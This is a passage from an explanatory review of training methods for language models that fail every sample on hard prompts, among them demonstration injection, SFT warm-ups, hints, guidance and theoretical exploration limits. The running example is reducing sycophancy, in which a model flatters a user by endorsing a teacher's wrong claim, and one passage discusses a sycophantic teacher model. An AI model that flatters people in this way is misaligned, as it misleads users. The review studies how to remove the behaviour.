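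On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for on-policy training with eight samples per prompt. Yan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems, a more direct test of uniform failure. The reward fell to zero when the model trained only on its own samples, and rose steadily with LUFFY. So injection can start learning on problems where on-policy training fails. But the loss of variety remains a concern, and *MOER* (2026), which builds on the same framework, describes it as a key issue.

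### Injection against a proper warm-up

Yan and colleagues also reported that LUFFY beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which scored 48.2%. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced that result to two software bugs that weakened the SFT baselines but not LUFFY. Training programs often split a batch into small pieces and add up their gradients. Under certain memory-saving settings, a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer. A second bug incorrectly weighted answers of different lengths. Fixing both raised the average score of SFT alone from 48.3% to 54.0% on one set of benchmarks.

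With working software, a warm-up followed by reinforcement learning beat every method they compared that mixes the two.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY, as reproduced by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| Best mixed method | 53.2% | 21.5% |

The reproduction of LUFFY was a single run, but even LUFFY's originally reported score of 50.1% is well below 57.0%. A difference in computation does not explain the gap either, because Qwen reached 55.6% with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT, using a little over half of LUFFY's computation.

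The gap was widest for Llama, whose pretraining included less mathematics. Its training reward started at about 60% when reinforcement learning followed SFT, but with LUFFY it started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. This makes sense because each group contained one demonstration and seven samples that nearly always failed, and LUFFY gives little weight to very unlikely tokens. For a model whose reward starts near zero, the evidence favours fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. However, Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and did not try injecting demonstrations after a warm-up, which might help further.

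### Using less outside text

Three newer methods use outside text more selectively. One uses it only for prompts the model fails, and the other two correct parts of the model's own answers.

*Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token of the student's own answer. A token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. This gives a signal even when every answer fails, but the signal is mostly negative. If the student gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.9, so the student learns that "Yes" was a poor choice without seeing a good answer.

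Their method, RSTG, uses ordinary GRPO whenever at least one of eight samples succeeds. When all eight fail, it does three things:

- It weights the teacher's scores by the share of the teacher's own eight attempts that succeeded.
- It uses only the tokens where the student was uncertain or disagreed strongly with the teacher.
- It fine-tunes the student on the teacher's shortest correct answer.

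With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4B model as the teacher, GRPO averaged 51.6% on mathematics. Adding distillation without these refinements gave 51.4%, even when limited to all-fail prompts. The weighting raised the average to 52.7%, and the choice of tokens then raised it to 53.2%. Fine-tuning on a plain demonstration brought it to 55.4%, which was about half of the total improvement. Gains over GRPO were smaller for the other two pairs of models, at 1.9 and 1.3 points.

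In *Recycling Failures*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the good part of a failed answer, using a method called SCOPE (unrelated to SCOPE-RL). A separate model scores each step for correctness, and SCOPE cuts the answer before the first step that scores 0.5 or less. DeepSeek-R1 then writes the rest. SCOPE repairs one answer per group, choosing a mostly correct one of typical length, and only if at least two answers failed, because repairing the only failure would leave no variation in the rewards. Training treats the original steps as an ordinary sample and DeepSeek-R1's continuation as a weighted demonstration.

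On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCOPE averaged 46.6%, compared with 39.2% for on-policy training and 43.4% for replacing a whole answer. Simply adding the step scores to the reward lowered the average to 37.7%, so the corrections seem to have helped more than the extra information about where the errors were. SCOPE also needs part of the model's answer to be worth keeping. If an answer opens with "Your teacher is right", the first sentence is already wrong, and repairing it would amount to writing a full demonstration.

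*MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model's answers while it is still writing them. In mathematics, the model writes up to 512 tokens at a time, and a second model reviews each passage, up to four times per answer. If the reviewer finds a wrong step, it deletes everything from that step on and writes at most 64 tokens, and the first model then continues. A few corrections can lead to answers that the model would almost never reach on its own. If each corrected token had a probability of 0.01, two corrections would make the answer 10,000 times more likely.

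MInTRL also avoids importance weights. It trains the model to satisfy

β × log(new probability of the answer / current probability) = reward − average reward of unassisted samples

where β controls the size of the change. If every unassisted sample fails and a corrected one succeeds, the right-hand side is 1. The target is then to make the successful answer e^(1/β) times as likely, whoever wrote it and however unlikely it was. In the version that usually scored best, a constant replaces the current probability of each outside token, because very small values there held back learning.

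The table compares the three methods with plain GRPO or similar training, and with a method that uses complete demonstrations. For RSTG, the demonstration method is ReLIFT, which fine-tunes on full answers to all-fail prompts. For SCOPE it is LUFFY, and for MInTRL it is SFT followed by GRPO. Scores are mathematics averages and are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different benchmarks.

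| Method and model | On-policy training | Complete demonstrations | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSTG, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.6% | 52.5% | 55.4% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% | 43.4% | 46.6% |
| MInTRL, Qwen3-1.7B | 17.7% | 25.2% | 35.5% |
| MInTRL, Qwen3-4B | 52.7% | 51.8% | 55.7% |

All three methods came out ahead, but some of the margins are less reliable than they look. Chen and colleagues report each method's score at the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, which tends to inflate scores. With the 4B model, MInTRL also barely beat MENTOR (55.4%), an earlier method that inserts expert guidance while the model writes. Ren and colleagues took their baseline settings from earlier papers, and their baseline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored only 42.0%. Given Limozin and colleagues' findings, such a weak SFT baseline is a reason to treat the comparison with caution.

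### Does the model learn the behaviour or copy the answer?

A common objection is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to memorize answers, while reinforcement learning teaches it something more general. Yan and colleagues' results seemed to support this. The training data was mathematical, and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 44.8%, against 57.3% for on-policy training. With the corrected software, Limozin and colleagues got 59.9% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. SFT alone reached 52.4%, so the reinforcement learning stage probably still matters for general ability.

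*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), giving both the same number of sampled answers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on a mixed dataset averaged 42.6% on general reasoning, and RL averaged 42.5%. When the answers came from a different model, Qwen3-14B, SFT scored 39.7%. The source of the answers apparently mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

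Memorization could still be a problem for alignment. If every demonstration opens by calling the claim a misconception, the model may learn that opening and use it on true claims too. A developer would need demonstrations in which the teacher is right, and test prompts unlike any of the demonstrations.

Imitation may also make a model's answers too uniform for later reinforcement learning to work. That happened with injection before LUFFY changed the weights. But it doesn't always happen. Limozin and colleagues found that variety stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning after SFT. SCOPE scored 13.5% higher than GRPO on a measure of diversity, and models trained with MInTRL were more likely than those trained with GRPO to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts.

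### When the demonstration does not suit the model

A correct answer can be a poor training example if the model would never reason that way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,428 olympiad problems with human solutions. The model did much worse, both before and after reinforcement learning, when it was fine-tuned directly on those solutions than when it was fine-tuned on answers it wrote itself after seeing part of a solution. They attribute this to the difference between human proofs and the model's own reasoning.

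Limozin and colleagues got excellent results from outside answers, but they used about 46,000 detailed, program-checked reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Such traces may be much easier for a language model to imitate than human proofs. The mismatch may also matter less for a short, honest reply about hot water than for an olympiad solution. A developer can check for a mismatch by measuring the probability the model assigns to each token of a proposed demonstration.

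The amount of outside text also matters. MInTRL worked best when outside text made up about 2–4% of the tokens, and with much more than that, it did worse than training with no corrections at all. This is consistent with the success of SFT on complete answers, because a warm-up can spend many steps making unfamiliar text likely before reinforcement learning begins.

### How good does the teacher have to be?

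Han and colleagues tested how much the teacher's ability matters for distillation. The student failed all eight attempts on about 9,000 of their 57,000 training problems. The teacher solved about 2,000 of those in all eight of its attempts. Distilling on only these 2,000 worked better than distilling on all 9,000, which worked better than distilling on the full set. When the teacher can't solve a problem reliably, its output seems to add mostly noise.

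A stronger teacher isn't always better. SCOPE's average fell only from 46.6% to 44.6% when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a weaker model, replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a stronger reviewer, and suggest that its corrections may be less natural for the model being trained. They also stop all corrections after an early phase, because reviewers make mistakes and the model needs less help as it improves.

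A model can also surpass its teacher. Pure distillation tends to stop near the teacher's level, but in MInTRL, a 4B model reached 55.7% on the mathematics benchmarks with help from a reviewer that scored 43.1%. Outside text helped the model reach successes, and training on the reward then improved on them.

In alignment training, the teacher may have the same fault that training is meant to remove. If a sycophantic teacher wrote the demonstration, SFT would train the model to imitate its flattery. Injection offers some protection, because an honest judge would give that answer a reward of 0. If the model's own seven samples also failed, every advantage would be zero. A developer who uses SFT should therefore run the judge on the demonstrations first.

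### Why past successes do not help

Answers from an older version of the model are also off-policy, and they have already been generated. A training program can store successful samples and reuse them, which helps when successes are rare. If the model corrected the physics teacher once in a thousand samples, the program could reuse that answer in many later groups. But if the model has never corrected the teacher, there is no honest answer to that prompt to reuse, and adding old failures to a group of new ones leaves every advantage at zero.

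Wu and colleagues show the limits of training a model on its own successes. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of the model only on correct answers it had produced unaided. Another copy also trained on correct answers it had written with the help of partial solutions. Both improved quickly at first, but the copy trained only on unaided answers finished lower on all three benchmarks, and on one of them it finished below a model with no fine-tuning.

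*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows the problem in a small game in which a model must press coloured buttons in the right order. When the code was green, blue, red, the model already succeeded 60% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red, red, green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. Because GRPO samples each group afresh, it can keep trying the same wrong sequences, whereas an agent that remembered its failures could have ruled them out one by one.

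## The case for guiding the model's own samples

Guidance uses outside information to change what the model tries, and the model is then trained on its own words. If an instruction to check claims leads the model to correct the physics teacher, training can reward a correction written in the model's own style. This may avoid the mismatch that makes some human solutions poor training text. The strategy prompts in PSRA are one of several kinds of guidance.

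| Guidance | Example for the hot-water prompt | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of a correct answer | The answer already begins "No, your teacher overstated this", and the model continues | One good answer per prompt |
| Written hint | "Look at how the result depends on conditions" | A person or model that knows the answer to each prompt |
| Solved examples | Two other conversations in which an assistant corrects a teacher | A few examples per task |
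| Instruction | "Check each claim against the evidence before you answer" | A description of the desired behaviour |

Giving the model the opening of a response can make almost any prompt easier because it supplies part of the answer. On hard MATH problems, *Off-Context GRPO* reports a success rate of 9% with no help and 79% with the whole reference solution in the prompt. An instruction gives away none of the answer, and the same sentence can be used for a whole dataset, but it helps only if the model can already do what the instruction describes.

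### Which prompt should the update use?

Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on the plain prompt and with a higher probability q when the prompt includes guidance. The developer samples answers with the guidance. The update then makes each answer more or less likely as a reply to a prompt, and the developer has to choose whether that prompt includes the guidance.

If the guidance stays in the prompt during training, training is on-policy and increases q. But users will send the plain prompt, so the developer wants to increase p. Because the model uses the same parameters for both prompts, p may rise too, an effect that *Reuse your FLOPs* calls back-generalization. This isn't guaranteed, and *Off-Context GRPO* gives a toy example in which the best model for the guided prompt is useless on the plain one.

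If the developer removes the guidance before the update, training acts directly on the plain prompt. The samples are then off-policy, because the model would rarely write them without help. The exact correction is again an importance weight, with the guided prompt in the role of the outside author:

w = P(answer given the plain prompt) / P(answer given the guided prompt)

*Off-Context GRPO* proves that this weight averages p/q over successful answers and (1 − p)/(1 − q) over failed ones. Successes that depended heavily on the guidance therefore count for little, and failures count for more than usual. The paper presents this as a sensible way to assign credit and notes that failures can still produce an update when p is close to zero.

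However, exact weighting brings back the vanishing signal, as it does with demonstrations. Let S and F be the average directions s of successful and failed answers to the plain prompt. With advantages of 1 − q for success and −q for failure, the corrected update averages

p(1 − q)S − (1 − p)qF

The average direction over all answers is zero, so (1 − p)F = −pS and the expression reduces to pS, which is the gradient of p. The average update is therefore no larger than without guidance.

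Practical methods soften the correction. *Off-Context GRPO* applies the weight token by token and clips it. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses a similar token-level ratio in which only the denominator includes the hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* relies mainly on unguided samples and accepts a guided sample only if it scores higher than all the unguided ones.

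### Training with an instruction to check claims

Suppose the model starts its reply to the hot-water prompt with an honest "No" once in 10,000 samples. The developer adds "Check each claim against the evidence before you answer", and the rate rises to one half. More than 99% of groups of eight samples now contain both honest and sycophantic answers. In a typical group, four honest answers have an advantage of +1 and four sycophantic ones have −1.

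The table shows this group's average push on the raw score of "No" for the plain prompt, assuming "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers.

| Update | Push towards "No" on the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary samples, no instruction | 0.0003 |
| Instruction kept in the prompt | No direct push; depends on carry-over |
| Instruction removed, exact weight | 0.0002 |
| Instruction removed, weight kept between ½ and 2 | 0.25 |
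| Instruction removed, no weight | 0.50 |

For a behaviour this rare, the developer therefore has to accept either uncertain carry-over or a biased update. Weighting each token separately doesn't avoid this choice, because the word "No" would still get a weight of only 0.0002. Training would mostly teach the model to continue an honest answer that it almost never starts.

The simplest biased update is to keep the honest answers and fine-tune the model on them with the plain prompt. This is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to behave without an instruction as it does with one. It also resembles a warm-up on demonstrations, except that the model writes them itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can follow. Keeping this phase short limits the risk of the collapse that *Off-Context GRPO* found when training continued for long on guided samples without correction.

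The developer should check the samples before using them, since an answer that begins "As you asked, I checked this claim" makes no sense once the instruction is removed. As with demonstrations, the training set needs prompts in which the teacher is right. The instruction also may not work at all. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found high rates of one form of sycophancy in every base model it tested, so this behavior can predate alignment training and may be hard to override with one sentence.

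### Openings from earlier successes

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, keeps the guidance in the prompt and relies on carry-over:

1. The starting model answers each problem repeatedly until it gets one answer right.
2. A program cuts that answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and adds each opening to a copy of the problem.
3. The model trains by on-policy reinforcement learning on the three guided versions and the plain problem.
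4. The update skips the tokens in the opening, so the model doesn't directly learn to imitate them.

The openings need to be this long to include the difficult step. In a test on five problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included a key idea, then rose sharply.

The main experiment used 1,000 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning on reasoning examples, had failed in all 512 attempts. The baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning with up to 64 samples per problem, SFT on the stored answers followed by reinforcement learning, and two methods, including LUFFY, that insert the stored answers during training. SFT followed by reinforcement learning was the strongest baseline.

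With equal computation, including what was used to find the first successes, PrefixRL beat that baseline by more than 45 percentage points on the plain versions of the training problems. With Qwen3-4B, it led by 30 points. PrefixRL also raised Llama's first-try accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 38.2% to 61.3%. Openings written by Qwen worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

These are large gains, but the SFT baseline had only one stored answer per problem. *Reuse your FLOPs* acknowledges that more answers would reduce the loss of variety that limited this baseline. The successful warm-ups by Limozin and colleagues used about 46,000 answers. The result shows that openings are a good use of a thousand answers, but it doesn't show that they beat a full warm-up. The model also had to solve every problem once before training could start, so openings for a behaviour it never shows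 would have to come from another source.

The paper proves that if some model can reproduce all the stored answers, any model that performs best on the guided and plain problems together also performs best on the plain problems alone. It also proves that ordinary reinforcement learning can need exponentially many samples where PrefixRL doesn't. The first result doesn't show that training will reach such a model, so the experiments on carry-over matter more.

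In one experiment, the researchers trained only on guided problems and tested on plain ones. When the training data included fairly short openings, accuracy rose first at those lengths, then with shorter openings, and finally with none. When it included only very long openings, accuracy on plain problems took much longer to improve, but the gain was measurable by 800 steps.

Another experiment tracked which method the model used on a single problem. At first, about 90% of its guided answers used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the openings mentioned. During training it used that theorem less and turned to Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its answers. Its answers to the plain problem changed in the same way, so it was not simply copying the openings.

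But the guidance has to be relevant. When the training prompt included a related problem with its solution, the model's chance of solving the target problem within four attempts reached 63%, versus 18% after ordinary training on the target alone. It also reached 60% on the related problem, which it was never asked to solve in training. Unrelated solved problems gave no such benefit.

This method may work less well for the hot-water prompt, because so much depends on the first word of the response. If the opening supplies "No" and the update skips that word, training rewards only what follows.

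### Hints that carry over

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Xia, Xu and colleagues, addresses carry-over by training a second model to write the hints. The method, HiLL, acts only when all eight samples fail. The hint writer receives the problem, one failed answer and a reference solution, and writes four hints. HiLL rejects hints that reveal the answer, and the main model draws eight new samples with each valid hint. HiLL then replaces the failed group with the samples from the best hint and updates the main model with that hint still in the prompt. It uses the scores of the four hints to train the hint writer.

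A hint scores well if it produces a mixed group and if the successful answers do not rely on it too much. For one answer, reliance is

r = ln P(answer with the hint) − ln P(answer without the hint)

Xia and colleagues prove that p ≥ q × e^(−r), where r is now the average over correct hinted answers. The hint's score is

[1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸] × e^(−r/(0.3 × length))

where length is the number of tokens in the answer. HiLL averages the per-token reliance over the correct answers and treats negative values as zero. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group of eight, and the second favours hints that the model could do without.

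The bound offers limited reassurance because it applies to the model before the update, so it does not show that training on a hinted success will raise p. It also implies that if the model almost never succeeds alone, any effective hint must have high reliance. In the example above, where an instruction raises honesty from 0.0001 to 0.5, r is at least ln(5,000), or about 8.5.

Dividing by length reduces this penalty. With r = 8.5, the second factor is 0.75 for a 100-token answer and 0.24 for a 20-token one. HiLL would therefore favour help with long mathematical solutions over help with short, honest replies.

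The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Scaf-GRPO: hints from an outside teacher | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| SAGE: hints from the model itself, based on the solution | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

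The last two rows test carry-over most clearly because they differ only in the penalty, which added 0.9 and 1.5 points. Without it, the model's reliance on hints rose throughout training, and the hints tended to supply the reasoning for the model. In one geometry problem, a 108-word hint produced without the penalty set up the coordinates and equations, and the model succeeded 38% of the time. With the penalty, an 18-word hint suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the model succeeded 13% of the time.

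HiLL's training steps took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as GRPO's, and the methods trained for the same number of steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether GRPO would catch up if it used as much computation as HiLL.

### Solved examples that gradually disappear

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) adds solved examples to training prompts and gradually withdraws them. At the start of training, each prompt has a 50% chance of including two examples from a small bank, and that chance falls steadily to zero by the last step. When a prompt includes examples, they stay in it for the update, but the model also practises without them from the beginning.

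They tested Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks with GRPO and with RLOO, which compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The table shows success rates when the prompt contained no examples.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with examples | RLOO | RLOO with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words | 53.3% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 67.3% |
| Make 24 from four numbers | 48.0% | 60.7% | 23.0% | 66.0% |
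| Spell a word backwards | 51.0% | 52.7% | 63.7% | 89.7% |
| Infer a rule for number sequences | 26.0% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Transform a matrix | 6.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

With GRPO, the examples also helped Llama-3.2-3B on all five tasks, by 1.3 to 8 points. But they can also hurt performance, as they did on two tasks with RLOO, perhaps because they suited those tasks poorly.

The untrained models could already solve a few of these problems. A harder experiment used Q, a programming language for financial databases, in which the starting model solved no problems without examples and 0.4% with them. GRPO raised the success rate to 5.0%, and GRPO with disappearing examples raised it to 26.3%. But the reward gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, so many failed programs could still provide a training signal.

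The model kept its advantage as the examples were phased out, which is good evidence against lasting dependence on them. The amount of help still affected success on the number-sequence task, which peaked at 31% when half the prompts initially had examples, compared with 26% when none did and 23% when all did. *CoDistill-GRPO* (2026) similarly found that giving a small model the first tokens of an answer throughout training made it unstable, so it limits this help to the early iterations.

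### Guidance during the reasoning

A model can also be guided while it generates a sample. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When All Rollouts Fail* that openings and hints can put a model in a position it could not reach by itself. Their method, PICO, never shows the guidance to the model being trained (the student). When all of the student's samples fail, a teacher model that can see an expert solution helps to produce one more. At each token, PICO keeps only the options that both models rank highly and chooses among them by the student's relative probabilities. If the new sample's answer is correct, the sample replaces one of the failures.

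PICO also limits how far the teacher can steer the student. It adds more of the teacher's choices to the options it keeps until those options hold at least a minimum share of the student's probability. PICO also uses the share they hold to correct each token's weight in the update.

PICO rescued up to 80% of all-fail groups. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 32.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% for GRPO, 29.8% for LUFFY and 25.5% for Prefix-RFT, which trains on expert openings followed by the model's own continuations. Sampling the extra answers directly from the teacher lowered PICO's average on the four mathematics benchmarks from 37.2% to 33.8%, so keeping those answers close to what the student would write seems to help.

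The same limit could make PICO ineffective against habitual flattery. If the student gives "Yes" a probability of 0.999, the other options together have only 0.001. Unless the minimum share is lower than that, PICO must allow "Yes", and the student will almost always choose it. PICO is better suited to failures that build up over many uncertain choices than to a single confident mistake.

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, insert hints into a larger model's reasoning and then fine-tune a smaller model on the result. The smaller model therefore learns from someone else's words, and the method is closer to demonstration. Their procedure, SPLICE, works as follows:

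1. The larger model attempts a problem.
2. A tutor model compares the attempt with a reference solution and cuts the reasoning after its last useful paragraph.
3. The tutor adds a hint in the larger model's style, which ranges from naming the next goal to carrying out the step where the model is stuck.
4. The larger model continues, and the cycle repeats until the tutor accepts the solution or the budget runs out.

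The larger model often ignored the hints or stopped reasoning soon after them. For 200 tokens after each hint, SPLICE therefore prevents it from ending its reasoning or using words such as "Wait" and "But".

SPLICE produced acceptable solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, including 1,362 that needed hints. After removing defective examples, Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the rest. It scored 64.4% on recent AIME competitions, compared with 60.6% after training on the larger model's unaided attempts and 59.9% after training on only the correct attempts. On olympiad proofs, it averaged 1.15 out of 7, compared with 0.97 and 1.04 respectively.

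The hints remain in the training text, so the smaller model learns to write them itself. It produced similar passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts, while models trained without hints produced none. This is a different way to avoid dependence on supplied hints, but it is unclear whether these passages caused the higher scores.

### Does the model come to depend on guidance?

A developer can measure how much the trained model depends on guidance by testing it with and without the guiding instruction. If the model corrects the teacher 95% of the time with the instruction and 5% without it, most of the behaviour still depends on the instruction.

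*Off-Context GRPO* compares the two kinds of update most directly. It took 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts and guided the model with parts of the reference solutions. PrefixRL and POPE, which puts part of a solution in the prompt, kept this guidance for the update. Off-Context GRPO removed it and applied clipped token weights. The table shows first-try accuracy without guidance.

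| Method | 7B, training problems | 7B, benchmarks | 3B, training problems | 3B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no guidance | 1.0% | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| PrefixRL | 4.0% | 28.4% | 4.5% | 23.4% |
| POPE | 6.8% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| Off-Context GRPO | 6.2% | 31.7% | 1.3% | 25.2% |

The paper emphasizes the benchmarks, where its own method did best. With a 1.5B model, PrefixRL fell further below GRPO, scoring 16.4% against 17.6%, and the paper concludes that smaller models are worse at carrying over what they learn with guidance. That is plausible, but the results for the two smaller models come from single runs. These openings came from reference solutions instead of the model's own successes, which may have disadvantaged PrefixRL.

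The results were different on the training problems, which the model had always failed. With the 3B model, both methods that kept the guidance improved much more than Off-Context GRPO, which barely beat ordinary training. This fits the formula for the weights, which shrinks the reward for successes the model was very unlikely to reach without guidance. Some of the improvement may come from memorizing the solutions, since the model saw parts of them during training. Even so, a developer who mainly wants to fix prompts the model always fails has reason to avoid a strong correction.

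Dependence on guidance is also less of a problem for some kinds of guidance than for others. Someone has to know the solution to write a mathematical hint, so hints can't be available for every new problem. An instruction to check claims doesn't depend on the answer, and the developer can leave it in the prompt after training. If honesty only partly carries over to prompts without the instruction, keeping the instruction can still help the deployed model, although the model may become sycophantic again wherever the instruction is missing.

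## Is the desired behaviour absent or only rare?

A model that fails on every sample drawn might still succeed once in a thousand tries, or so rarely that nobody will ever see it. Exploration through varied sampling can help only in the first case, because it can find only answers that have a realistic chance of appearing. Demonstrations work in both cases. Guidance and easier prompts can work only if the model succeeds under some other prompt.

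A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so no answer is strictly absent, although some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens and can make an answer impossible to produce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore asks whether successes are common enough to find with a feasible number of samples. If they are not, the behaviour is absent in practice.

### What a run of failures rules out

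Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n samples all fail, to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Samples, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 128 flattering answers about hot water, the model might still correct the teacher 2.3% of the time. At that rate, about one in six groups of eight answers would contain an honest one, and ordinary training could start without a remedy. If the true rate were one in a billion, all 128 answers would almost certainly still be flattering, and training would never start.

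Testing on other prompts can mislead too. Qu taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but had never practised combining them. On 150 test problems that required both, every model failed all 64 attempts at every problem.

Qu then trained all three models with GRPO. The two Qwen models stayed at zero, while Gemma-3-1B reached an average success rate of 48%. According to the logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples before this training, even though it had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. A developer should therefore look for successes across the whole training set before concluding that a behaviour is absent.

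### Guessing a hidden string

When successes are rare enough, no method of exploration can find them in a reasonable time. *Reuse your FLOPs* proves this with a hidden string of H random bits. On each try, the learner writes H bits and gets a reward of 1 only if they all match. A failure rules out only the string the learner wrote. After M tries, the chance of having found the hidden string is at most M/2^H. With H = 40, that chance is below 0.1% even after a billion tries.

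This limit applies to every learner that receives only the final reward. A novelty bonus could at best stop the learner from trying the same string twice.

A single correct answer removes the difficulty. Supervised fine-tuning could copy it. PrefixRL would supply the first 39 bits so that the learner had to guess only the last, then supply 38, and so on. A learner with perfect memory would need at most two tries per bit, or 80 in all. PrefixRL needs more samples than that, but the number still grows only polynomially with H.

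The puzzle is an extreme case because only one string succeeds, a partial match earns nothing, and other problems give no information about the answer. By contrast, a model could correct the physics teacher in many ways, and it may already have learned the physics.

### What the starting model must cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs that the puzzle combines: how many answers the learner must have scored, and how many it must generate. They measure the starting model's coverage by

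C = the largest value of P(answer under the best model) / P(answer under the starting model)

taken over all prompts and answers. The best model is the one with the highest reward after a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If it would give a particular honest answer with probability 0.9, and the starting model gives that answer with probability 0.0001, then C is at least 9,000. A large C means poor coverage.

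Poor coverage does not necessarily increase the number of answers a judge must score. The analysis assumes that an answer's reward depends on a limited number of features, so scoring one answer also gives information about others that share its features. A learner that carefully selects answers for scoring can work out which features earn reward.

It must still generate an answer that has them. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples roughly proportional to C, up to a limit set by the number of features and the strength of the drift penalty. Otherwise, it must have at least an eighth of all possible answers scored. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many samples but sends the judge only those with unfamiliar features. This could save a lot of money if the judges are people, but the algorithm still has to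 draw the samples.

In this framework, the learner sees only answers it has sampled, along with their features, so the result limits what it can find by sampling. A developer can still write an honest answer and train the model on it directly.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, apply a similar argument to a whole set of prompts. They study a simplified language model in which training changes only the final layer. They assume that each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens, and that some setting of the final layer scores every correct next token above all the alternatives by at least a margin γ.

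Suppose the starting model, or base model, gives the correct answer to a prompt with probability α. If α isn't tiny, a version of policy gradient can raise it to 1 − ε after roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks. If the base model does no better than random guessing, α is about 1/k^N, where k is the number of possible tokens. The cost then grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer at least 1% of the time on 90% of the prompts and does no better than guessing on the rest. Training can reduce the average error to about 10%, and the work required depends on a factor of 1/0.01, or 100. Going much lower may require searching about k^N answers, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the answer length. With 50,000 possible tokens and ten-token answers, that is about 10^47. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model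 barrier and prove that in the worst case no other learner limited to final rewards can avoid it.

A checker that scores every token as the model writes it removes the barrier. The search then grows with N × k, which is 500,000 in this example. But such a checker must recognize the correct answer token by token, so it contains almost as much information as a demonstration.

They also compare Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500. The post-trained model is more reliably correct on most problems, but both models have an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest ones. This fits the theory, although the true rates could be slightly above zero.

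### Do language models face the worst case?

These proofs use worst-case problems. Foster and colleagues use a single prompt, so the model has no others to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu let prompts share parameters, but choose the prompts and features so that learning on some helps too little with the rest.

Real prompts often have more in common. Gemma's few successes on training prompts led it to solve test problems that it had always failed. *Reuse your FLOPs* also notes that the transfer it reports from guided to plain prompts would be impossible for a learner that stored separate parameters for every situation.

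Improving a model on some prompts doesn't guarantee that it will improve on others, even though the same parameters are used for both. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yang repeatedly trained an 8B model on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did no better on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set. The training was short, so the result doesn't rule out transfer at larger scale, but it shows why a developer can't assume that success with one user will teach the model to disagree with another.

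### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

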